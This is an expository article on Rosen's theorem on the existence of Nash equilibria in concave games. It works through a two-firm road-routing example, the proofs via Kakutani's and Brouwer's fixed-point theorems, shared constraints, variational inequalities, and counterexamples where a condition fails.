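# Rosen's theorem: when a game with continuous choices has a Nash equilibrium, and how the result is used in routing and resource sharing

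## What the theorem says and the ideas it uses

Rosen's theorem is a result in game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each party's outcome depends on what the others choose. It gives conditions under which a game has a Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. The theorem applies to players who choose from a continuous range, such as how much traffic to send down a road or how much bandwidth to claim, rather than from a short list of options. It comes from J. B. Rosen's *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games* (Econometrica, 1965).

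People mostly use the theorem to show that a model has an equilibrium. They check a few properties of the choices and payoffs, and if all of them hold, an equilibrium exists, even if no one can write it down. Traffic models are a natural application. According to *Uniqueness of Equilibria in Atomic Splittable Polymatroid Congestion Games* (2015), the kind of game in the example below has been used to model packet routing in communication networks, road traffic and logistics.

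### Two firms and two roads

Two haulage firms, A and B, each send 600 trucks a day from the same port to the same city. They can use a north road and a south road. If one unit of traffic is 100 trucks, each firm has 6 units to send. The north road takes 10 minutes plus one minute for every unit of traffic on it, from either firm. The south road takes 16 minutes plus one minute per unit. Each firm wants to minimize the total driving time of its own trucks and does not care about the other firm's.

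A game consists of players, a set of choices for each player, and a rule that determines each player's result from everyone's choices. Here the players are the two firms. A player's strategy set contains all the choices open to that player. Firm A chooses how to split 6 units between the roads, so its strategy set contains every number a from 0 to 6, where a is the amount it sends north and 6 − a is the amount it sends south. The number a need not be whole. A strategy profile is one choice for every player, so here it is a pair (a, b), where b is the amount firm B sends north.

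The load on a road is the total traffic all players put on it, which is a + b in the north and 12 − a − b in the south. The latency is the cost per unit of traffic as a function of the load, which here is the driving time. *Routing Game on Parallel Networks* (2018) treats the same set-up with any finite number of parallel links, where the latency of each link also depends only on its total load.

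A cost is what a player minimises and a payoff is what a player maximises. Putting a minus sign in front of a cost turns it into a payoff without changing anything about how the player behaves. Firm A's cost is its traffic on each road times the latency of that road, added up:

C_A(a, b) = a(10 + a + b) + (6 − a)(28 − a − b).

Suppose firm B sends 4 units north. If A sends a units north, its cost is 2a² − 16a + 144, which is lowest at a = 4, where it equals 112. Sending everything south costs A 144, sending everything north costs 120, and an even split costs 114. A player's best response is a choice that is optimal for that player when the others' choices stay fixed, so A's best response to b = 4 is a = 4. For a general b, A's best response is a = 6 − b/2. Since the firms are alike, B's best response to a is b = 6 − a/2.

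In a Nash equilibrium, every player's choice is a best response to the others' choices. Both formulas hold only when a = b = 4, so that is the equilibrium. Each firm sends two thirds of its trucks north, and neither could do better by changing only its own split.

All of these choices are pure strategies, meaning definite choices, whereas a mixed strategy is a probability distribution over choices. The two are easy to confuse in a traffic model. A firm that sends 3 units down each road every day plays a pure strategy, while a firm that tosses a coin each morning and sends all 6 units down one road plays a mixed one. The average traffic is the same, but the average cost is different. With b = 4, the steady split costs A 114, and the coin toss costs A (144 + 120)/2 = 132 on average.

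### Marginal cost

There is a quicker way to find the equilibrium, and routing arguments rely on it constantly. A player's marginal cost on a road is the rate at which the player's own total cost rises as that player adds traffic there. If a player has x units on a road with load z and latency ℓ(z), the cost on that road is x·ℓ(z). An extra bit of traffic has to pay the latency itself, and it also slows down the x units that the player already has there. The product rule gives both parts:

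marginal cost = ℓ(z) + x·ℓ′(z),

or in words, latency + own traffic × slope of latency. The slowdown of other players' trucks does not appear, because the player does not pay for it. For a straight-line latency αz + β the formula becomes αz + β + αx, the form in *Complexity and Parametric Computation of Equilibria in Atomic Splittable Congestion Games* (2018). That paper also proves, for straight-line latencies, that a division of traffic is an equilibrium exactly when every player uses only routes on which that player's marginal cost is least.

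In the example both slopes equal 1. Suppose A splits evenly while B sends 4 north. The north road then has load 7 and latency 17, so A's marginal cost there is 17 + 3 = 20. The south road has load 5 and latency 21, so A's marginal cost there is 21 + 3 = 24. Firm A can lower its cost by moving some trucks north. When both firms send 4 north (a = b = 4), the latencies are 18 and 20, and each firm's marginal costs are 18 + 4 = 22 and 20 + 2 = 22, so neither has a reason to move any trucks. The latencies still differ at this equilibrium because each firm is big enough to slow its own trucks, and so leaves the faster road a little underused.

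### The conditions in plain terms

Rosen's theorem assumes that the set of allowed strategy profiles is compact and convex, and that each player's payoff is continuous in the whole profile and concave in that player's own strategy.

A set of real numbers or vectors is compact if it is bounded and contains its own boundary. The numbers from 0 to 6, endpoints included, form a compact set. Without the endpoints, the set is not compact, and a firm that wanted to send as much as possible north would have no best choice, because for any amount below 6 there is a larger one that is also below 6. The set of all non-negative numbers contains its boundary but is unbounded, so it is not compact either.

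A set is convex if it contains the straight segment between any two of its points. The interval from 0 to 6 is convex, but the set {0, 6} is not, because it doesn't contain the points in between, such as 3. In the road example, convexity means that the firms are free to split their traffic.

A function is continuous if it has no jumps, meaning that a small enough change in the input changes the output as little as one likes. The latency 10 + z is continuous, but the cost of using a road with a flat toll that starts at load 5 is not, because it jumps at that load.

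A function is convex if, between any two points on its graph, the graph never rises above the straight line joining them. In symbols, f(tx + (1 − t)y) ≤ t·f(x) + (1 − t)·f(y) for every t between 0 and 1. For example, f(x) = x² equals 1 at the midpoint of 0 and 2, which is less than 2, the average of its values at those points. A concave function satisfies the reverse inequality. The square root is concave, and at the midpoint of 0 and 4 it equals √2 ≈ 1.41, which is more than 1, the average of its values at those points. Straight lines are both convex and concave. The negative of a convex function is concave, and vice versa.

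The concavity condition applies only to each player's own choice, with everyone else's held fixed. This is much weaker than concavity in all the variables at once. The theorem covers the road example even though A's cost is not convex in a and b together. For any fixed b, the cost is a parabola in a that opens upwards, so it is convex in a. But it equals 116 at (2, 6), 108 at (4, 2), and 114 at the midpoint (3, 4), which is more than the average of the first two values, 112.

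### The statement

Suppose a game has n players. Player i chooses a vector xᵢ of real numbers, and S is the set of allowed profiles x = (x₁, …, xₙ).

Suppose that the set S of allowed profiles is non-empty, convex and compact, and that each player i's payoff uᵢ is continuous on S and concave in the player's own choice xᵢ for every fixed choice of the others. Then S contains a profile x* in which no player i can raise uᵢ by changing only xᵢ* while keeping the profile in S.

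Suppose that S is non-empty, convex and compact, and that each player's cost Cᵢ is continuous on S and convex in xᵢ for every fixed choice of the others. Then S contains a profile x* at which no player i can lower Cᵢ by changing only xᵢ* while keeping the profile in S.

*The generalized Nash game proposed by Rosen* (Calderón and Cotrina, 2023) uses the version for costs, which is usually handier for traffic. A game that meets the conditions is called a concave game. When each player's strategy set does not depend on the others' choices, S is the set of all combinations of strategies, and we only need to check that each strategy set is non-empty, convex and compact. For the two firms, S is the square of pairs (a, b) with both numbers between 0 and 6. The costs are polynomials, so they are continuous, and the coefficient of a² in A's cost is 2, so A's cost is convex in a. The same holds for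 B. The game therefore has a Nash equilibrium, and we can conclude this without solving for it.

Rosen's theorem needs concave payoffs, and therefore convex costs. The subject is often mislabelled "concave costs", which is an easy mistake because Rosen's phrase "concave game" refers to what players maximise, while people who work on traffic think in terms of what players minimise. Altman, Hanawal and Sundaresan (2016), in *Generalising Diagonal Strict Concavity Property for Uniqueness of Nash Equilibrium*, state explicitly that a routing game with convex costs fits Rosen's framework once each player maximises the negative of the cost.

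Concave costs describe bulk discounts, where each extra unit costs less than the last. Suppose shipping an amount x by either of two routes costs √x. A firm with 6 units pays √6 ≈ 2.45 if it uses one route and 2√3 ≈ 3.46 if it splits them evenly, and any other split also costs more than using one route. If another firm's choice changes the cost of each route, the first firm's best response can jump from sending everything by one route to sending everything by the other. Some games with concave costs do have equilibria, but Rosen's theorem can't be used to prove it. The theorem requires each player's total cost, which is its own traffic times latency, to be convex, but the latency function itself need not be.

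### What the conclusion covers

The theorem yields at least one equilibrium, and a pure one. No player has to randomise.

A game that meets the theorem's conditions can have more than one equilibrium. Suppose two players each pick a number between 0 and 1, and each tries to minimize the squared difference between the two numbers. This game meets the conditions, and every pair of equal numbers is an equilibrium. The squared difference is also strictly convex in each player's own choice (its graph lies strictly below its chords), so even this stronger condition does not guarantee a unique equilibrium.

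The theorem also does not guarantee that the equilibrium is good for the players as a group. At a = b = 4 the two firms together spend 8 × 18 + 4 × 20 = 224. If each sent 3.75 units north instead, the total would be 223.5. The saving is small in this example, but the firms would not stay there, because A's best response to B sending 3.75 is to send 4.125.

The theorem also does not show how to reach an equilibrium. Suppose player 1 chooses x and player 2 chooses y, both between −1 and 1, with payoffs xy to player 1 and −xy to player 2. Each payoff is linear, and therefore concave, in that player's own choice, and the only equilibrium is (0, 0). If the players start at (1, 1) and take turns choosing best responses, player 2 switches to −1, then player 1 switches to −1, then player 2 returns to 1, and then player 1 returns to 1. They are back at (1, 1), so the cycle repeats forever.

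Rosen's proof, like Nash's, yields no efficient algorithm, as Becker, Fries and colleagues (2025) point out in *Efficiently Computing Equilibria in Budget-Aggregation Games*. Papadimitriou, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Zampetakis (2022) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Multi-player Concave Games and Kakutani Fixed Points* that finding even an approximate equilibrium of a concave game is PPAD-complete. This means it is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of a general two-player game with finitely many options, for which nobody knows a fast algorithm. Many particular games, including the two firms' game, are far easier to solve than this worst case.

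### From Nash to Rosen

The line of results begins with John Nash, who proved in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (1950) that an equilibrium in mixed strategies always exists when each player has finitely many pure strategies and may randomise over them. The proof uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which concerns maps that send each point to a set of points.

Nash's theorem is a special case of Rosen's. A mixed strategy over k options is a list of k non-negative numbers that add up to 1, and these lists form a convex compact set. The expected payoff is linear in a player's own probabilities, so it is concave. Rosen's theorem also allows strategy sets that are not sets of probabilities, and payoffs that are concave but not linear in a player's own strategy.

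Two extensions appeared in 1952. In *A social equilibrium existence theorem*, Gerard Debreu let the other agents' actions restrict each agent's choices. Kenneth Arrow and Debreu then used that theorem to prove that a competitive economy has an equilibrium. Separately, Ky Fan and Irving Glicksberg extended Kakutani's theorem to infinite-dimensional spaces. In *A Further Generalization of the Kakutani Fixed Point Theorem*, Glicksberg concluded that a game with continuous payoffs and compact strategy sets has an equilibrium in mixed strategies, even without concavity.

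If the strategy sets are convex and every payoff is strictly concave in the player's own choice, players do not randomise in equilibrium. Against any mixture by the others, a player's expected payoff is an average of strictly concave functions, so it is also strictly concave and has a single best choice. An equilibrium strategy must put all its weight on that choice, so it is pure. If payoffs are concave but not strictly concave, a player may have several best choices, and a different argument is needed.

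When each player's strategy set doesn't depend on the other players' choices, the 1952 results already cover Rosen's existence claim. They are also slightly more general, because the theorem that Calderón and Cotrina credit to Debreu, Glicksberg and Fan requires only quasi-convex costs, meaning that the cost between any two points never exceeds the larger of the costs at those points. This overlap is why the same fact appears under different names. *Linear Regression Games* (2020) attributes it to Debreu, and *PPAD-membership for Problems with Exact Rational Solutions* (2023) cites "the Debreu-Fan-Glicksberg theorem" for routing games.

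Rosen's existence theorem also covers games in which the players share a constraint. For instance, if a north road admits at most 7 units in total, A's options shrink as B sends more. Debreu had allowed for such dependence, but only under a continuity condition on how each player's options vary with the others' choices. Calderón and Cotrina give a convex compact set of profiles for which that condition fails, so Rosen's theorem applies but the Arrow–Debreu version does not apply directly. They also derive Rosen's theorem from the 1952 theorem for separate strategy sets by converting the original game into a two-player game.

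Rosen's 1965 paper also gives a condition for the equilibrium to be unique, now known as diagonal strict concavity, which limits how the players' payoffs interact as well as how each one curves. In the abstract, "strictly concave" games are those that meet this condition. The game of matching numbers above does not meet it. Rosen also described an adjustment process, a system of differential equations for how fast each player's choice changes when the players are out of equilibrium, and proved that under the same condition the process settles at the unique equilibrium from any starting point. The paper ends with a gradient method for computing that equilibrium.

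## How the proof works

Given a profile x, each player picks a best response to what the others do in x, and these picks form a new profile. A player may have several equally good choices, so x can lead to several new profiles. The best-response map B sends x to the set B(x) of all of them. A profile x is a Nash equilibrium exactly when it belongs to B(x), because both mean that each player's choice in x is a best response to the others' choices. Nash called such a profile "self-countering". To prove that a game has an equilibrium, it is enough to show that B has a fixed point, which is a profile x* that belongs to B(x*).

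For the two haulage firms, B(a, b) is the single profile (6 − b/2, 6 − a/2). It sends (0, 0) to (6, 6), (6, 6) to (3, 3), and (4, 4) to itself. We can find this fixed point by solving the two equations a = 6 − b/2 and b = 6 − a/2. Rosen's theorem also covers games with no known formula for the best responses, so its proof uses a fixed-point theorem to show that a fixed point exists.

### Brouwer's theorem and Kakutani's theorem

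L. E. J. Brouwer's 1911 theorem applies to ordinary functions. If S is a non-empty, compact and convex set of real vectors, and f is a continuous function from S to itself, then f(x*) = x* for some x* in S.

Brouwer's theorem is easy to prove in one dimension. Let f be a continuous function, meaning one with no jumps, from the interval [0, 1] to itself. Then f(x) − x is at least 0 at x = 0 and at most 0 at x = 1, so it must equal 0 somewhere in the interval. The proof is much harder in higher dimensions. *Formalizing Scarf, Brouwer, and Nash in Lean* (2026) derives Brouwer's theorem from a combinatorial theorem of Herbert Scarf, then derives Nash's theorem for finite games. The proofs are written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

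Brouwer's theorem is enough for the two firms because their best-response map is a continuous function from a square to itself. In general, a player can have several best responses, so the map gives a set instead of a single point and Brouwer's theorem doesn't apply. Shizuo Kakutani extended the theorem to such maps in 1941. Let S again be non-empty, compact and convex, and let φ assign to each point x of S a non-empty convex subset φ(x) of S. If φ has a closed graph, then some x* in S belongs to φ(x*).

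The graph of φ is closed if y belongs to φ(x) whenever the points x(1), x(2), … approach x, the points y(1), y(2), … approach y, and each y(k) belongs to φ(x(k)). Many texts require upper semicontinuity instead. Kapron and Samieefar (2024) state the theorem that way in *The Computational Complexity of Variational Inequalities and Applications in Game Theory* and point out that a closed graph is enough when S is compact.

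### Matching pennies

Matching pennies, an example in *Nash Equilibrium and Minimax Theorems via Variational Tools of Convex Analysis* (Bao, Mordukhovich and Nam, 2024), shows why the sets matter. Two players each lay down a penny. Player 1 wins the other's penny if the faces match, and player 2 wins if they differ. If player 1 plays heads with probability p and player 2 plays heads with probability q, player 1 expects 2q − 1 from heads and 1 − 2q from tails, and so (2p − 1)(2q − 1) overall. Player 2 expects the negative of that.

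When q is below one half, player 1's best response is p = 0, and when q is above one half, it is p = 1. When q is exactly one half, heads and tails are equally good for player 1, so every p from 0 to 1 is a best response. Player 2 wants the faces to differ, so player 2's best response is q = 1 when p is below one half, q = 0 when p is above one half, and any q from 0 to 1 when p is exactly one half.

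Both graphs fit in a square with q on the horizontal axis and p on the vertical axis. Player 1's graph runs along the bottom edge to the middle, straight up to the top edge, and then right along that edge. Player 2's graph runs up the right edge to half height, straight across to the left edge, and then up that edge. They meet only at the centre, (1/2, 1/2), where the vertical stretch of player 1's graph crosses the horizontal stretch of player 2's. Those stretches consist of the tied best responses. If only p = 0 and p = 1 counted as best responses to q = 1/2, and only q = 0 and q = 1 as best responses to p = 1/2, the graphs would never meet.

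If the players can only make pure choices, the only possible outcomes are the four corners of the square, and none of them is an equilibrium. Player 2 wants to switch when the faces match, and player 1 wants to switch when they differ. Brouwer's theorem doesn't apply to the best-response map, because any rule that picks one best response for each q has to jump from 0 to 1 at one half, so it isn't continuous.

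Kakutani's theorem nevertheless follows from Brouwer's, using increasingly close continuous approximations to the set-valued map. In matching pennies, for example, we can replace player 1's jump with a steep ramp from 0 to 1 and make the ramp steeper and steeper. In general, let S lie in d-dimensional space and fix a positive whole number m. Choose finitely many points of S such that every point of S is less than 1/m from one of them, and pick one value of φ at each chosen point. Let f(x) be a weighted average of the values picked at chosen points less than 1/m from x, with weights that fall continuously to zero as the distance approaches 1/m. Then f is continuous, and its values lie in S because S is convex, so Brouwer's theorem gives a point z(m) with f(z(m)) = z(m).

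So z(m) is a weighted average of values of φ at points very close to z(m), and d + 1 of those values are enough to express it. Because S is compact, z(m), the d + 1 values and their weights all converge along some subsequence as m grows. Let z be the limit of z(m). The points where φ took those values also approach z, so each limiting value is in φ(z) because φ has a closed graph. Since z is a weighted average of these limiting values and φ(z) is convex, z is in φ(z).

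### The proof, one hypothesis at a time

Suppose first that each player i has a strategy set Sᵢ that doesn't depend on the others' choices, so that S contains every combination of strategies. Let x₋ᵢ be the choices of everyone except player i, and let uᵢ(yᵢ, x₋ᵢ) be player i's payoff from playing yᵢ while the others play x₋ᵢ. The proof consists of showing that the best-response map B meets Kakutani's conditions.

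With x₋ᵢ fixed, player i's payoff is continuous in the player's own choice, and the set of choices Sᵢ is compact, so the payoff attains a maximum on Sᵢ. Each player therefore has at least one best response, and B(x) is non-empty.

Best responses form a convex set. Suppose yᵢ and zᵢ are both best responses and both yield M. Any point between them is in Sᵢ, because Sᵢ is convex, and concavity says that

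uᵢ(t·yᵢ + (1 − t)·zᵢ, x₋ᵢ) ≥ tM + (1 − t)M = M.

The payoff can't exceed the maximum M, so the point in between also yields M and is a best response. Each player's set of best responses is therefore convex, and so is B(x), the set of all combinations of these responses. The proof uses concavity only here, and quasi-concavity, which corresponds to quasi-convexity when players minimize costs, would be enough.

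The graph is closed. Suppose x(k) approaches x, y(k) approaches y, and every y(k) belongs to B(x(k)). Take any alternative zᵢ in Sᵢ. For every k,

uᵢ(yᵢ(k), x₋ᵢ(k)) ≥ uᵢ(zᵢ, x₋ᵢ(k)).

Payoffs are continuous in the whole profile, so both sides converge, and the inequality still holds in the limit because it holds for every k. Player i therefore does at least as well with yᵢ as with zᵢ against x₋ᵢ. This is true for every zᵢ and every player, and y lies in S because S contains its boundary, so y belongs to B(x). Continuity in the player's own choice would not be enough, because the others' choices also change with k.

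Finally, S is non-empty, compact and convex because each Sᵢ is. Kakutani's theorem therefore gives a profile x* in B(x*), and x* is a Nash equilibrium.

Nash's 1950 proof has the same steps, and in a footnote he thanks David Gale for suggesting Kakutani's theorem. Authors now often shorten the argument to a sentence or two. For example, *The Game of Marginal Utilities* (2026) checks the strategy sets and payoffs, notes that the best responses have non-empty compact convex values and a closed graph, and concludes that an equilibrium exists.

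### Rosen's sum for shared constraints

The argument above fails when the players share a constraint. With the limit of 7 units on the north road, for example, S contains only pairs with a + b ≤ 7. At (2, 2), each firm's best response is to send 5 units north, the most the limit allows while the other sends 2. Together they would send 10, so the best-response map sends (2, 2) to a point outside S, and Kakutani's theorem doesn't apply to it.

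The closed graph can also fail, because a player's options can change abruptly. Calderón and Cotrina give an example with a cone-shaped set S. Player 1 picks a point on its base, a half-disc, and player 2 picks a height. The tip is directly above one end of the half-disc's curved rim. At that end, player 2 may choose any height from 0 to 1, but at every other point of the curved rim the only height available is 0. Suppose player 2 wants to be as high as possible. As player 1's point slides along the rim towards the end below the tip, player 2's best response stays at 0, then jumps to 1 at the end itself.

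Rosen avoided both difficulties by replacing the players' separate maximisations with a single one over S. For two profiles x and y, define

ρ(x, y) = u₁(y₁, x₋₁) + u₂(y₂, x₋₂) + … + uₙ(yₙ, x₋ₙ).

Each term of ρ(x, y) is the payoff a player would get by switching alone to their part of y while everyone else stays at x. Let Γ(x) be the set of profiles y in S that maximise ρ(x, y). A player's switch can produce a profile outside S even when x and y are both in S, so the payoffs must be defined, continuous and concave at those profiles too. Most cost formulas meet this requirement.

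The three conditions of Kakutani's theorem hold as before. A maximum exists because S is compact and ρ is continuous. The maximisers form a convex set because ρ is concave in y, as a sum of functions that are each concave in one player's part of y. The graph is closed because ρ is continuous and y ranges over the same set S for every x. The theorem therefore gives a profile x* in Γ(x*).

Kapron and Samieefar reproduce the short argument that x* is an equilibrium. If it weren't, some player i could do better by switching to a choice yᵢ that keeps the profile in S. Let y be x* with only player i's choice changed to yᵢ. The i-th term of ρ(x*, y) is larger than the i-th term of ρ(x*, x*), and every other term is the same, so ρ(x*, y) is larger than ρ(x*, x*). This contradicts the choice of x* as a point where ρ(x*, y), over all y in S, is largest at y = x*.

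For the firms with the 7-unit limit, Γ minimises the sum of the two costs. It maps (2, 2), where separate best responses gave (5, 5), to (3.5, 3.5), which is its fixed point. Rosen's argument shows that every fixed point of Γ is an equilibrium, but Calderón and Cotrina note that the converse fails for shared constraints in general. For example, (4, 3) is also an equilibrium under the limit, since both firms would like to send more north and neither can, but Γ maps it to (3.75, 3.25). The fixed points of Γ are a special kind of equilibrium, the normalised equilibria discussed under "Sharing a limited resource".

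If the strategy sets are separate, the players' parts of y vary independently. Each term of ρ depends on only one player's part, so maximising the sum means maximising each term on its own. Γ(x) is then exactly B(x), and the proof reduces to the previous one.

The payoffs in Rosen's sum must be concave, not just quasi-concave, because a sum of quasi-concave functions need not be quasi-concave. Suppose two players have payoffs y₁² and y₂², and S is the segment of non-negative pairs with y₁ + y₂ = 1. Each payoff rises with the player's own choice, so it is quasi-concave. But the sum is largest at (1, 0) and (0, 1) and smaller everywhere between them, so its maximisers don't form a convex set. Later authors extended Rosen's result to quasi-convex costs by a different reduction.

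Calderón and Cotrina use the same sum in a two-player game to derive Rosen's theorem from the existence theorem for separate strategy sets. One player picks x in S to be as close as possible to y. The other picks y in S to minimise the sum of the costs each original player would have if they alone switched from x to their part of y. Each player's cost is convex in their own choice, so an equilibrium exists. The first player can always match y exactly, so x = y at this equilibrium, and x is an equilibrium of the original game. Yu and colleagues proved that the existence theorem for separate strategy sets also implies Kakutani's theorem, so a fixed-point theorem of this strength is hard to avoid in the general case.

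Before Rosen, Hukukane Nikaido and Kazuo Isoda had studied a close relative of his sum in 1955. It amounts to ρ(x, y) − ρ(x, x), the total of what the players would gain if each switched alone. *Existence of Multilateral Nash equilibria for families of games* (2026) gives the main fact about it, that x is an equilibrium exactly when the largest value over y is zero. With no limit on the north road, at (3, 4) firm A could save 2 by moving to 4, and firm B could save 0.5 by moving to 4.5, so the largest value is 2.5. At (4, 4) it is 0.

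### A second route, through gradients

When costs are differentiable, there is another proof that uses only Brouwer's theorem. Let F(x) be the list of each player's cost gradient with respect to that player's own choice. F is the pseudogradient of the costs. For the two firms,

F(a, b) = (4a + 2b − 24, 4b + 2a − 24).

The first entry is A's marginal cost in the north minus A's marginal cost in the south. At (3, 4) it is 20 − 24 = −4, using the marginal costs found earlier, and at (4, 4) both entries are 0.

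A variational inequality asks for a profile x* in S such that

F(x*)·(y − x*) ≥ 0 for every y in S.

In words, if we count only the effect of each player's change on that player's own cost, no small move from x* towards another allowed profile lowers the sum of the players' costs. If x* is in the interior of S, F(x*) must be 0, but on the boundary it need not be. Suppose the south road took 40 minutes, rather than 16, plus one per unit. Then both firms would send everything north, and F(6, 6) = (−12, −12). Each firm would like to send more north, but it has no more trucks. Every allowed y has entries of at most 6, so F(6, 6)·(y − (6, 6)) is never negative.

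With separate strategy sets and costs that are convex in each player's own choice, the solutions of the variational inequality are exactly the Nash equilibria. The proof starts from a fact about one convex differentiable function f on a convex set K: a point x* minimises f on K exactly when ∇f(x*)·(y − x*) ≥ 0 for every y in K. If x* is a minimum, then f can't fall as one sets off from x* towards y, so its slope in that direction is at least 0. Conversely, a convex function lies on or above its tangents, so

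f(y) ≥ f(x*) + ∇f(x*)·(y − x*) ≥ f(x*).

At an equilibrium, each player's own gradient satisfies such an inequality, and adding these inequalities gives F(x*)·(y − x*) ≥ 0. Conversely, if x* solves the variational inequality, choosing a y that differs from x* only in player i's choice makes all the other terms zero. This leaves the inequality for player i, so player i's choice is a best response.

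Under a shared constraint, the second half of this argument still works, so every solution is an equilibrium. The first half can fail, because moves that each player could make alone may break the constraint when made together. Under the 7-unit limit, for example, (4, 3) is an equilibrium, but F = (−2, −4) there, and moving to (3, 4) gives 2 − 4 = −2, which violates the inequality. Applying the one-function fact to Rosen's sum of costs over S shows that the solutions are exactly the fixed points of Γ.

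It remains to turn the variational inequality into a fixed-point problem. Let P(z) be the point of S nearest to z, the projection of z onto S. Bao and colleagues list the properties that the argument needs. For a closed convex set there is exactly one nearest point. Projection never increases the distance between two points, so it is continuous. And a point w of S is the projection of z exactly when (z − w)·(y − w) ≤ 0 for every y in S. Now fix a positive step size γ and define

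T(x) = P(x − γF(x)).

In the map T(x) = P(x − γF(x)), every player takes a step downhill on their own cost, and the projection P returns the profile to S if it has left. A point w in S is the projection of z exactly when (z − w)·(y − w) ≤ 0 for every y in S. With z = x* − γF(x*) and w = x*, this means that T(x*) = x* exactly when −γF(x*)·(y − x*) ≤ 0 for every y in S, which is the variational inequality. If F is continuous, T is a continuous function from S to S, and Brouwer's theorem gives a fixed point.

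At (3, 4) with γ = 0.1, the two firms' gradients are −4 and −2, so T gives (3.4, 4.2). In matching pennies with γ = 1/4, player 1 moves from p to p + q − 1/2, cut off at 0 and 1. Near q = 1/2 this changes p only slightly, whereas the best response jumps between 0 and 1, so Brouwer's theorem works for T but not for best responses. Bao and colleagues use this map with a step size of 1 to give a short proof of Nash's theorem. Papadimitriou and colleagues recount that Nash, after the first proof, also found that Brouwer's theorem was enough. Applying T repeatedly need not lead to a fixed point, though, and finding one can be hard in general, as discussed in "Computing the equilibrium and checking the answer".

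The gradient proof needs differentiable costs with continuous gradients, while the Kakutani proof also covers costs with kinks, such as a charge per unit that goes up once a firm passes a threshold. Brouwer's theorem can handle these costs too if we maximise ρ(x, y) − |y − x|² over y instead of ρ(x, y). The subtracted penalty makes the function strictly concave in y, so there is exactly one maximiser, and it varies continuously with x. Brouwer's theorem then gives a profile x* that is its own maximiser. If some y in S had ρ(x*, y) larger than ρ(x*, x*) by g > 0, then moving a fraction t of the way from x* to y would gain at least tg, by concavity, and incur a penalty of only t²|y − x*|². For small enough t the gain is larger than the penalty, which contradicts the choice of x*. So x* also maximises ρ(x*, y) without the penalty, and it is an equilibrium by Rosen's argument. Papadimitriou and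 colleagues add a quadratic term to the payoffs in their analysis, and compare it to one that John Geanakoplos used in 2003 to prove from Brouwer's theorem alone that an economy has equilibrium prices.

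## Checking each condition, and what happens when one fails

A game that breaks one of Rosen's conditions may have no equilibrium. When players have separate strategy sets, *Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport* (2025) states the conditions in the form most people check, as properties of each player's strategy set and payoff. The table gives a quick test for each condition and the usual fix when it fails.

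| Condition | Quick test | Usual repair |
|---|---|---|
| Non-empty set | Find one profile that meets every constraint | Relax a constraint |
| Convex set | Every constraint is linear, or has the form "convex function ≤ number" | Let players split or randomise |
| Compact set | Every quantity has a lower and an upper limit, and the constraints use ≤, ≥ or =, never < or > | Add the endpoints, or add a bound that no best response would exceed |
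| Continuous payoffs | No ties, thresholds or divisions by zero in the formula | Smooth the jump, or use a theorem for discontinuous games |
| Payoff concave in own choice | Second derivative in the player's own choice is never positive (for costs, never negative) | Check quasi-concavity, or accept a mixed equilibrium |

### The strategy sets

Convex constraints together define a convex set, so one can check them one at a time. Requiring traffic amounts to be nonnegative and add up to a fixed demand gives a convex set. Requiring whole-number amounts generally does not, and neither does a rule like "send nothing or at least 2 units", because 1 lies between the allowed amounts 0 and 2 but is not allowed. Matching pennies with pure choices fails only the convexity condition, and letting players randomise fixes this. Traffic that must take a single route also fails the convexity condition ("Routing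 when traffic cannot be split").

Constraints can also conflict. If a firm must send 6 units over two roads with limits of 2 and 3, no profile is allowed, so no equilibrium exists.

A one-player game shows why the set must be compact, since an equilibrium of such a game is a best choice. If the player picks a number x strictly between 0 and 1 and receives x, there is no best choice, just as there was none for the haulage firm without the endpoint 6. There is also none if the player may pick any positive number, because x + 1 always gives a higher payoff than x.

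A two-player game can have no equilibrium even if each player has a best response to every choice the other could make. Suppose player 1 chooses any number x ≥ 0 at cost (x − y − 1)², and player 2 chooses any number y ≥ 0 at cost (y − x − 1)². Each player's best response is to choose a number exactly 1 above the other's, but x = y + 1 and y = x + 1 can't both hold.

Adding the endpoint fixes the open interval example, because x = 1 is then the equilibrium. This works only if the endpoint makes sense in the model and the payoff is still continuous there, which is a difficulty for bids of zero (discussed in "Sharing a limited resource").

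If a player's set of choices is unbounded, we can still use the theorem if we find a bound that no best response would exceed. Suppose two producers choose amounts x and y, each at least 0, and sell at a price of 12 − x − y per unit, with no production costs. Producer 1 earns x(12 − x − y). Producing more than 12 makes the price negative and loses money whatever the other producer does, while producing nothing earns 0. So we can limit each producer to amounts from 0 to 12, and the theorem then guarantees that this smaller game has an equilibrium, which is (4, 4). It is also an equilibrium of the original game, because neither producer would gain by going above 12.

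In general, each player must have a best response within their own bounds as long as the others stay within theirs. The game in which each player wants to be 1 above the other has no such bounds. If we cap both players at 10, Rosen's theorem applies and yields the equilibrium (10, 10), but without the cap either player would move to 11.

If we can't find suitable bounds in advance, we can choose artificial ones and check where the equilibrium lies. When payoffs are concave and the equilibrium is strictly inside the artificial bounds, it is also an equilibrium of the original game. If a choice outside the bounds gave a player a higher payoff, then by concavity a small step towards it would also raise their payoff. That step would stay inside the bounds, which contradicts the equilibrium we found.

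### Jumps in the payoffs

Suppose one player picks x from 0 to 1, endpoints included, and receives x if x is below 1 but nothing if x = 1. The set of choices is compact and convex. The payoff is concave, because its graph is a straight line with only the last point moved down, and every chord to that point lies below the line. But the payoff is not continuous at x = 1, and the player has no best choice, since the payoff gets as close to 1 as one likes without reaching it.

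A concave function on an interval can jump only at the ends, and only downwards. So a payoff that jumps in the middle of the player's own range, as with a flat toll that starts once the load reaches 5, fails both the continuity and concavity conditions.

Jumps in a player's payoff caused by another player's choice are easier to miss. Suppose x and y both lie between 0 and 1. Player 1 chooses x and gets a payoff of x if y is at least 1/2, and −x otherwise. Player 2 chooses y and gets a payoff of −(y − 3/4 + x/2)². Each payoff is continuous and concave in that player's own choice, so checking only own choices would miss the jump in player 1's payoff at y = 1/2. Player 1's best choice is x = 1 when y is at least 1/2, and x = 0 otherwise. Player 2's best choice is y = 1/4 when x = 1, and y = 3/4 when x = 0. Whatever player 1 chooses, player 2's best response makes player 1 want to switch, so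 the game has no equilibrium.

We can repair this game by replacing the switch at 1/2 with a steep ramp, so that player 1's payment per unit rises steadily from −1 at y = 0.49 to 1 at y = 0.51. Rosen's theorem then applies, and the equilibrium is x = y = 1/2, where player 1's payment per unit is 0. Whether this repair is acceptable depends on how sharply the real charge switches. In the one-player game, raising the payoff at x = 1 from 0 to 1 removes the jump. If the jump is real, an approximate answer may be enough, since a player who picks 0.99 gets within 0.01 of the payoff's upper limit.

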